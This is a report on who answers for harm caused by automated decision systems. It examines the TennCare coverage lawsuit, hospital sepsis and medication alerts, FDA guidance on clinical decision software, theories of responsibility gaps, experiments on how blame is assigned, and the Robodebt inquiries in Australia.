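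TennCare's director blamed inaccurate data, worker mistakes and system defects. According to WKMS's *Federal court* (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw held TennCare responsible whether the error came from the system or its staff. This was sensible for the people who had lost coverage, because they could not have worked out whether Deloitte, a call-centre contractor or a state employee had made the mistake. Deloitte and the state can settle between themselves whether the company should bear some of the cost.

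The judge found violations of the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He ruled against TennCare's misleading notices and its practice of closing appeals for lack of a factual dispute. The plaintiffs did not win on every point; they failed to prove, for example, that TennCare had no system for accommodating people with disabilities.

The people who lost coverage had asked for changes to the programme and the return of their coverage, not damages. They proved that TennCare broke the law, but according to Selendy Gay (2024), one of their law firms, the judge sent both sides to mediation over what he should order TennCare to do. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee confirmed in September 2024 that its ruling was neither final nor open to appeal (*Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, 2024).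 Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since, and there is no sign of a later order on the remedy.

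## Clinical alerts in hospitals

Hospital alerts tend to fail differently from TennCare's system, whose mistakes staff often did not know about until a patient complained. In a hospital, a nurse, a physician and a specialist team may all see the same warning about a patient, and each may reasonably expect one of the others to act on it.

This matters most for urgent conditions such as sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Sepsis can look like many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to check every patient's record for signs of it.

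### From a score to a dose of antibiotics

Suppose a woman is recovering from surgery on a hospital ward. Nurses enter her pulse and temperature in her electronic record, which also holds her blood results and medicines. A widely used model from Epic, an American company that sells record systems, uses this information to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At 18:30 her score passes the hospital's threshold and triggers an alert.

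Who notices a sepsis alert depends on the hospital. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (2024), Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors at three English hospital trusts. In one trust, the alert is an icon that changes colour without interrupting anyone. In the other two, a box also pops up when someone on a ward opens or closes the patient's record, and staff who can prescribe get different options from those who can't.

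Responsibility for responding to a sepsis alert can get lost at each step. A nurse can recheck the patient's blood pressure but has to find a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor must then decide that sepsis is likely and order tests and treatment, and a nurse has to give the drugs.

| Step | Who may see it | Who can act | How it ends up with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score passes the threshold | Anyone looking at the record or patient list | Nobody, until someone looks | A coloured icon is not addressed to anyone |
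| The alert reaches staff | Nurse, physician, sometimes a specialist team | The nurse can reassess, the physician can treat | Each assumes another is dealing with it |
| Someone acknowledges it | Everyone with access to the record | Whoever clicked, within their role | Colleagues take the click to mean treatment has begun |
| The nurse calls a doctor | Nurse and doctor | The doctor | The doctor is busy and each thinks the other will call back |
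| The doctor orders tests | Doctor, nurse, laboratory | Whoever reads the result | The doctor goes home before the result arrives |
| The shift changes | Outgoing and incoming staff | Incoming staff | The alert looks as if someone has already handled it |

*Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure* (2026) describes similar trouble with urgent laboratory results at two Chinese hospitals. "Calling is easy; closing the loop is hard," a laboratory worker told the researchers. Laboratory staff could not tell whether the person who answered had the authority to act, or whether anyone had treated the patient. At night, their calls often reached the nurses' station, and the nurse then had to find a physician who might be in the middle of a procedure. An acknowledgement click does not show whether the recipient can act or whether the patient has been treated, either. A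 timer could pass an unanswered alert to someone else, but it would not help if someone acknowledged the alert and then did nothing.

Shift changes can worsen accountability gaps when hospitals silence repeat alerts. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) simulated reducing interruptions by silencing further alerts for a patient for eight hours after each one. Under this rule, if a nurse acknowledged an alert at 18:30, phoned a doctor and left at 19:00, the night nurse would get no new alert until 02:30, even if the patient's score stayed high. Hospitals could avoid this by ending the silence at each handover, though this would produce some extra alerts.

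Specialist teams help only when they are on duty. Two of the English trusts had nurse-led outreach teams around the clock, while the third had a sepsis team that worked office hours. Emergency staff at the third trust told Lazzarino and colleagues that they could not always respond to alerts in time because of their workload and poor communication within the department. The staff wanted a team they could call at any hour.

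The hospital's records may not show afterwards who did what. A consultant described a case in which the nursing notes recorded a patient receiving antibiotics about an hour before the electronic entries for the prescription, at 13:30, and the dose, at 13:31. The staff had sensibly treated the patient first and completed the documentation later. But someone who looked only at the electronic times would conclude that the patient had waited an extra hour.

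### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The best-known outside test, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021, found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and gave staff about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

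Wong and colleagues think one cause may have been that the model counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. If a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the score goes up, but by then the doctor doesn't need the alert.

Epic's second model, released in 2022, can be retrained on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. They also report the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

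| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to deal with for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new model did better than the old one at every site and threshold. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old model's flagged visits involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, the new model remained moderately accurate, but the old one did not.

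The model still produces many false alarms. At Michigan, these figures imply about 6,100 flagged visits in four months, or 50 a day, of which seven involved sepsis. The model would have missed another four or five sepsis cases a day. Wong and colleagues also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. With those cases included, the model would have caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients were presumably ill enough on arrival that staff didn't need an alert.

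The selective-labels problem also applies here, so the real share of missed cases could be higher still. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If neither the model nor the staff noticed that a patient had sepsis, the case would not appear as a miss.

### Do the alerts save lives?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to treat the patient sooner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts had measured what happened in practice. Wong and colleagues did not study whether Epic's second model reduced deaths.

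The most prominent study that did look at deaths concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed and used in five hospitals. TREWS marks patients on the clinician's list without interrupting the clinician. A clinician who opens the alert can see what triggered it and record whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts in the system's first two years, an unusually high rate.

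*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the sepsis alert system TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. Researchers analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives this as a relative reduction of 18.7%.

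The study compared quick responses to alerts with slow ones and had no group without alerts. Clinicians might have noticed many of the quickly confirmed cases without an alert. Freethink also points out that slow responses may have come from small or overwhelmed teams, whose patients could have done worse for that reason alone.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 500 patients with sepsis are on quiet wards, where 12% die, and 500 are on busy wards, where 20% die, and the alert doesn't change any patient's outcome. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on quiet wards and 40% on busy ones. The patients whose alerts are confirmed within three hours then include 400 from quiet wards and 200 from busy ones, and 88 of these 600 die, or 14.7%. Of the other 400 patients, 72 die, or 18%. Mortality is therefore 3.3 points lower among patients whose alerts were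 confirmed quickly, although the alert had no effect.

The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so their result is better evidence than this example would be. But they could adjust only for what they had measured. Clinicians at these hospitals were more likely to dismiss alerts on evening and night shifts, and for patients who lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis. Both factors could affect a patient's chances of survival with or without an alert, so they could make the result misleading.

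In the SCREEN trial, Saudi researchers introduced a sepsis alert to 45 hospital wards at randomly chosen times between 2019 and 2021. The alert flagged patients with at least two of three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Solomon (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, reports that among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was active.

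This trial is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers also trained the ward staff and expected the nurse and physician who received an alert to acknowledge it and document their response. The trial tested these measures together with the alert, so it does not show what the software would achieve alone.

Smaller trials have measured how soon patients get antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in a Thai hospital, where an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In an American emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in that trial also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next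 four weeks. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the alert, since a second person then had a reason to follow up on the antibiotics.

### When clinicians override medication alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors about prescriptions, for example when two drugs interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

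Override rates like these do not show how many of the decisions were mistakes. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy but she has since taken penicillin safely, her doctor is right to dismiss the warning. If the allergy is real and the doctor dismisses the warning out of habit, the patient may be seriously harmed, or may by luck come to no harm.

One large hospital in the 2025 review averaged 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that were significant. If doctors there had overridden 87% of alerts, they would have accepted about six per admission, which could have included all four significant alerts or none. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

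*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but only 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Nearly all the overrides, 845 of 882, were for patients with a record of earlier use of these painkillers. Clinicians overrode only about 4% of the warnings for other patients. A patient's past experience with a drug is reasonable to consider, though it doesn't guarantee that the next course will be safe.

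Clinicians may also override an alert with a promise to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. In almost nine out of ten overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Those overrides were justified if the clinician followed through. Some clinicians wrote that they were leaving the matter to another physician. That may be right if a kidney specialist manages the patient's medicines, but the specialist won't know about the warning unless someone passes it on.

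How often doctors accept a warning also depends on how hard it is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the design does not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital that issues 52,146 reminders and stops 517 prescriptions should ask whether it needs the reminders. It should also check the mandatory alerts for mistakes, because doctors may find them hard to override even with good reason.

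### Who sets the threshold and retires bad alerts

The vendor of a sepsis model usually supplies the score, and the hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. The hospital has to base that choice on its own data. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases. If Michigan had used that threshold instead of 14, it would have missed many more cases. The TREWS team set a separate threshold for each hospital, aiming to catch 80% of past cases. But Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis models without first testing them on their own patients.

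Someone also has to notice when an alert is no longer useful. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives examples from one search for such alerts. One, meant to remind staff to check the medicines of newly admitted patients, also interrupted outpatient clinicians who opened the record. Another, about suicidal thoughts, relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for admission, and gave nurses no way to act on it. Nurses and doctors can keep dismissing such an alert, but only someone who controls the system can fix it or switch it off.

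Two of the trusts that Lazzarino and colleagues visited used the same record system. Staff at one complained of too many alerts. The other had cut its pop-ups over the years after finding that they did more harm than good, and had held weekly meetings where staff of all ranks could discuss how the sepsis alert should work. The difference seems to have come from how each trust managed its alerts.

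Old models can stay in use for years after a better one comes out. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using its second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic could stop supplying the old model, and the hospitals could switch to the new one, but a nurse who receives the old model's alerts can't do either.

Suppose the woman on the ward dies after waiting six hours for antibiotics. Epic could point out that the hospital chose the threshold and the staffing. The hospital could point out that the nurse acknowledged the alert, and the nurse could say that she phoned a doctor and that seven out of eight of these alerts were false. Even if all of this is true, the family still would not know who should explain the death.

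An inquiry could make more progress by asking what each party was able to change. Epic should answer for whether its model works as described, because hospitals can't fully inspect a proprietary model. The hospital's system owner should answer for the threshold, the false alarms and the handover, since only the hospital can measure and change all three. The nurse and doctor should answer for what they did with the time and information they had. If the nurse phoned a doctor who agreed to come and never did, the doctor should answer for that, but so should the hospital if it had one doctor covering five wards.

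### Can anyone check the basis in an emergency?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical alert software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, a program must meet several criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one is that the program must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

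According to CITI Program, which trains researchers, the FDA's view is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the test of whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, because they lack the time. The FDA previously considered urgent decisions under a different criterion, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving them did not change the agency's overall approach. National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

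Covington notes that the guidance does not define "time-critical". But Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example from the guidance that the FDA would still regulate, a program that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert that gives a few hours' warning seems at least as urgent. Hospitals can still use a program that fails the test, but the FDA oversees it as a device instead of leaving the checking to the clinician.

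The FDA's doubts are reasonable for a complicated model but less so for a simple one. A doctor can check the rule in the SCREEN trial at the bedside in a couple of minutes, by counting the patient's breaths, taking her blood pressure and talking to her. Epic's second model combines perhaps hundreds of small decision trees, which nobody could work through on a ward. A doctor can only look at the main factors behind the score and examine the patient.

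An emergency consultant told Lazzarino and colleagues about using a similar approach, checking whether the patient's condition and observations fit the alert. This is a good way to catch false alarms, but it would not reveal a flaw in the model, such as the first Epic model's reliance on antibiotics. It also cannot help a patient for whom no alert appears.

The hospital has to provide time for even this check. At ten minutes each, Michigan's 50 flagged visits a day would take more than eight hours of a clinician's time. A large hospital could manage that if it assigned the work to someone. If it expects nurses and doctors to fit the checks around their other patients, they may have no time for an independent review, even if the software allows one.

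## The pattern the cases share and where blame lands

The number of reviewers in the bank, benefits and hospital cases ranged from none to several, so it doesn't explain why finding someone to answer for the harm was so hard. It helps to sort the people in each case by the four conditions for accountability.

| | Bank of America's claim filter | HMRC's travel-data checks | A hospital's sepsis alert |
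|---|---|---|---|
| Control over how the system worked | Executives and the teams that built the filter | Staff at the planning workshop, with no system owner above them | The vendor over the model, the hospital over the threshold and staffing |
| Knowledge of the person's situation | The cardholder | The claimant, and a payroll system that staff consulted too late | The nurse, and the doctor after examining the patient |
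| Authority to change the outcome | Staff who reconsidered claims, but only after the denial | Compliance staff, within guidance that called for suspension | The doctor |
| Duty to answer to the person harmed | Vendors' agents took the calls; the bank answered to regulators much later | Phone staff took the calls; senior officials answered to MPs | The nurse and doctor for their own actions, nobody for the whole sequence |

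In the bank and benefits cases, the people who set up the system did not see individual cases, the people who saw cases could not change the system, and the people who heard the complaints had no control over the cases or the system. TennCare divided the work in the same way among the director who approved the software, the workers who could correct one file at a time, and the contractor's call-centre staff.

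Any organisation with millions of cases will divide its work, and this does little damage if each group passes on what it learns. In the cases in this report, the groups were slow to do so. TennCare's staff settled so many appeals in the appellant's favour that someone should have asked why, and HMRC's busiest week for new enquiries came after it had realised something was wrong.

The hospital fits this pattern less well. A doctor at the bedside can have control, knowledge and authority at once, and the danger is that everyone waits for someone else to act. Giving staff more power would not fix that, though it might have helped Bank of America's phone agents.

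### Three explanations

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He still preferred to judge officials individually, by what they did, what they knew and whether they could have done otherwise. He objected to automatically blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, and to blaming everyone collectively, which makes it hard to tell a major contribution from a trivial one.

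HMRC's rollout fits Thompson's description, because separate groups matched the records, moved the payroll check, approved the programme and suspended the payments. Bank of America's filter is a weaker example. Many people worked on the bank's response to fraud, but presumably only a small group decided to deny claims automatically. A large organisation can claim that responsibility was spread across many people even when only a few made the key decision.

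The responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004 begins with the machine. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

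Very little in these cases needs that explanation. The systems at Bank of America, HMRC and TennCare were all simple enough for their owners to understand. Epic's second sepsis model comes closest to needing it, since nobody on a ward could say exactly why a patient scored 36 and not 38. But such a model can still be fairly predictable across thousands of patients. A hospital can measure how often the alerts are wrong overall, and that is enough to choose a threshold responsibly.

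*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses more on where blame goes after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, whether or not anyone intended this.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to infer that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily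 on human error. Even the presidential commission that found systemic problems at the plant wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The bank and benefits cases do not show this pattern. Regulators fined the bank, auditors criticised HMRC, a judge held TennCare responsible, and no analyst or caseworker became publicly associated with any of these failures. One reason may be that these systems harmed thousands of people in much the same way, and one person's carelessness would be an odd explanation for so many similar errors. Uber's test car killed one pedestrian while one person was at the wheel. A patient's death from sepsis looks more like the Uber case, so the nurse who acknowledged the alert has more reason to worry about being blamed than an HMRC officer does.

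This explanation rests on a few cases that were large enough for courts and auditors to investigate. If a bank disciplines an analyst for releasing one fraudulent payment, outsiders will probably never hear about it. Moral crumple zones could therefore be common inside organisations but seldom appear in the public record.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because we can hold someone responsible in several ways: by treating an act as a reflection of their character, asking them to justify it, or imposing a sanction. When one of these makes no sense, another may. Perhaps nobody on the ward deserves blame for a patient's late antibiotics, but the hospital can still explain its staffing and change it. Tigard thinks these practices can extend to the technology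 itself. That seems less helpful for a fraud filter, which cannot explain or correct itself unless its owner sets it up to do so.

In 2022, Peter Königs challenged people who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when one occurs and why it would be bad. The first challenge is serious for anyone who sees a gap in the Bank of America case, because a bank that switches on a filter it expects to reject honest customers is responsible for those rejections, even if it couldn't have named the customers in advance. The second challenge is harder to answer if responsibility means deserved blame. Once the victims have received compensation and someone has repaired the system, it isn't obvious what anyone still lacks if no individual deserves punishment.

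One reply is that Tigard and Königs discuss whether someone can be responsible, while a person in trouble needs someone already assigned to respond. A Bank of America cardholder facing eviction needed an employee who could unfreeze the account that week, not a regulator who would determine who was responsible long afterwards.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, draws a related distinction for academic peer review. A reviewer who submits objections written by an AI system may be formally responsible for them but unable to evaluate or defend them. It is easy to say who is responsible for that review, but an author whose paper was reviewed this way still can't get questions about it answered. A caseworker who confirms a flag without knowing what triggered it is in the same position as the reviewer when a claimant calls.

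Harm can also result from several small, excusable mistakes. A nurse phones once and doesn't call back, a doctor is busy with another emergency, and a manager has chosen a defensible threshold. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require a culprit, so the hospital can owe the family an explanation even if everyone behaved reasonably. Königs could still fairly say that some deaths are bad luck and that nobody needs to invent a culprit. The sceptics are probably right that these cases had no shortage of responsible people, but the people harmed had no way to reach them in time.

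### Experiments on blame

Elish's examples come from famous accidents, and a critic could say she chose the ones that suited her argument. Experiments can test whether people with no stake in a system still blame its human operator.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 jury-eligible Americans to read 16 reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over beforehand. Participants assigned fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

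The average answer was 12.5. Avery varied how much time the driver had, how difficult the conditions were and how often the AI usually handed over control. None of the 16 reports averaged above 28, even though some described a driver who had to take over at short notice in torrential rain. In two more groups of 30, Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that made it. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so naming the people behind the software made almost no difference.

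Avery's bail experiment is closer to a decision pipeline. Its 130 participants read about a judge who received a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault. About $5,000 would have been more usual, but the judge followed the recommendation. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert.

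When the adviser was an AI, the average on the fault scale was 37.6, so participants put more of the fault on the judge. When the adviser was a human expert, the average was 46.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from an equal split. Participants also thought the AI had much less capacity for moral judgement than either person. Avery suggests that people look for someone who can be morally at fault, and that when the adviser is a machine, only the judge qualifies.

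The bail result is more persuasive than the car result because it includes a human adviser for comparison. Without that comparison, the drivers' low score could mean that people blame whoever had control last. But the difference in the bail study is only about nine points, and a single scale forces participants to take fault from one party to give it to the other. Some of the blame may also be justified, because the scenario required judges to review every case and not let the recommendation decide it.

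A further experiment with 80 people tested a remedy. Avery told half of them about research showing that handovers disadvantage the person who takes over. They averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 in the other half. The text they read stated explicitly that handovers set people up to fail, so it may have told them which answer to give. In a real trial, opposing lawyers would presumably object to that text.

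In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues used much larger samples and let participants rate the human and the machine separately. In their scenarios, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers and the other is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. Either can be a person or a machine.

If the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved, participants blamed the backup driver, whether human or machine. But when both erred, because the main driver made a mistake and the backup driver failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

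| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| Similar scenarios, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last result is the smallest, but it deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest and most representative sample. The bias is probably real, but a bias of 2.6 points would rarely decide who loses a lawsuit. All five studies used invented crashes, and Awad and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern will extend to judges, doctors and other professionals.

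In the first study, participants gave a machine an average of 68 points of blame when it was both the main driver and the backup. When it shared the car with a human who also made a mistake, they gave it 57 points as the main driver and 53 as the backup, for the same behaviour. If people react to decision pipelines in the same way, a reviewer who fails to catch an error still reduces the blame on the system, which would give a deployer a reason to keep reviewers even if they correct nothing.

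The same experiments suggest another reason for reviewers to accept recommendations they doubt. An analyst who overrules a correct flag, like the driver who swerves off a safe course, takes nearly all the blame, while one who accepts a wrong flag shares it with the system.

Research on medical malpractice supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 experiment in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had also missed the abnormality, that did little to protect the radiologist. Jurors tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. That information would matter a great deal to the analyst at the hypothetical bank, where most flags are false.

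The radiology participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen their first reactions. Avery cites research in which group discussion made people's positions more extreme.

### How Robodebt created debts

Formal inquiries tried to assign blame for the whole Robodebt system, an automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme ran from July 2015 until November 2019. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

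Australia calculates these benefits from what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on the benefit. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

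Averaging works only if someone's pay hardly changes from one fortnight to the next. The people most likely to need benefits are those who move in and out of work, whose pay is least likely to be steady.

Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged income, but they usually treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payroll details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If the recipient didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the default was to average the income and raise a debt.

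Removing most of the human checks allowed the department to go from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If each had needed an hour of an official's time, the weekly total would have occupied 500 full-time staff. The savings that made the scheme attractive depended on leaving this work to the recipients.

### Four inquiries, four questions

Several bodies have examined Robodebt, and each could answer only the question that the law had given it.

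| Body | Question | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court, 2019–2021 | Were the debts lawful? | The government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was not | Refunds and a settlement, at public expense |
| Royal Commission, 2023 | What happened, and why? | An unlawful scheme, with severe criticism of ministers and officials | Recommendations, and referrals to other bodies |
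| Australian Public Service Commission, 2024 | Did officials breach their code of conduct? | 12 current and former officials had, 97 times | Sanctions only for those still employed |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 | Did six named people act corruptly? | Two did and four did not | No referral for prosecution |

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, had the widest remit. In *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, the ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek quote the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and write that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. A Royal Commission cannot convict or discipline anyone, so this one referred people to other bodies. It also asked for one chapter of its report to stay sealed to avoid prejudicing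 any later proceedings.

The Public Service Commission could find a breach of the code without proving that an official had been dishonest. Failing to seek legal advice or to tell a minister about a serious problem can be enough. This probably helps explain why it found as many as 97 breaches. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of them. But the law allows sanctions only against current employees, so officials who had retired or resigned faced a damaging finding but no sanction.

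The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford additional information* describes how the commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the referrals, partly because it thought a new investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence. People complained, and the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision despite declaring a conflict of interest. An independent delegate reversed the decision in February 2025. The investigation produced admissions that changed the result, so the commission's prediction about new evidence was wrong.

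The inquiries also disagreed about some people, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission found that he had misled cabinet, according to Jose's *Australia inquiry says ex-PM Morrison misled cabinet on debt recovery scheme*. The anti-corruption commission did not find him corrupt, and it attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over Robodebt but Morrison cleared*. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) presents this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's key findings about him.

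The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission concluded Campbell knew the proposal to cabinet was misleading and chose to stay silent. The anti-corruption commission cleared her of corrupt conduct. An official can breach the code 12 times without being corrupt because the two bodies apply different tests. This is legally reasonable, but it leaves the public with three official accounts of the same person's conduct.

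### Why the lies were easier to pin down than the harm

On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people referred to it, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not try to decide who had caused the harm to recipients. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the investigation covered only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

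Withnell was a general manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law. In 2015 Withnell told two Social Services officials that the new system would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that he knew and intended that automatic averaging would be central to the system.

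Wilson was a deputy secretary at Social Services. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, asked the department about the scheme. The commission found that Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply. In a later reply, she claimed that the advice concerned a different proposal and that changes to the use of averaging meant a new law was no longer needed. The commission found that she knew these claims were misleading.

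Each of these acts had one author, a known audience and an approximate date. Withnell met all four conditions at the same time, because he controlled what he told his colleagues, knew that it was false, spoke with a senior official's authority and had a duty to be honest. The commission didn't need to know how the computer system worked or what had happened to any recipient.

Attributing the student's A$5,525 debt to Withnell would be much harder. His statement influenced officials who helped prepare a proposal, which the cabinet approved. Other staff built the system that sent a letter to the student, who no longer had her payslips. At almost every step, someone else could have stopped the scheme or asked for legal advice. Many of those people knew only some of the facts, and some relied on assurances from colleagues.

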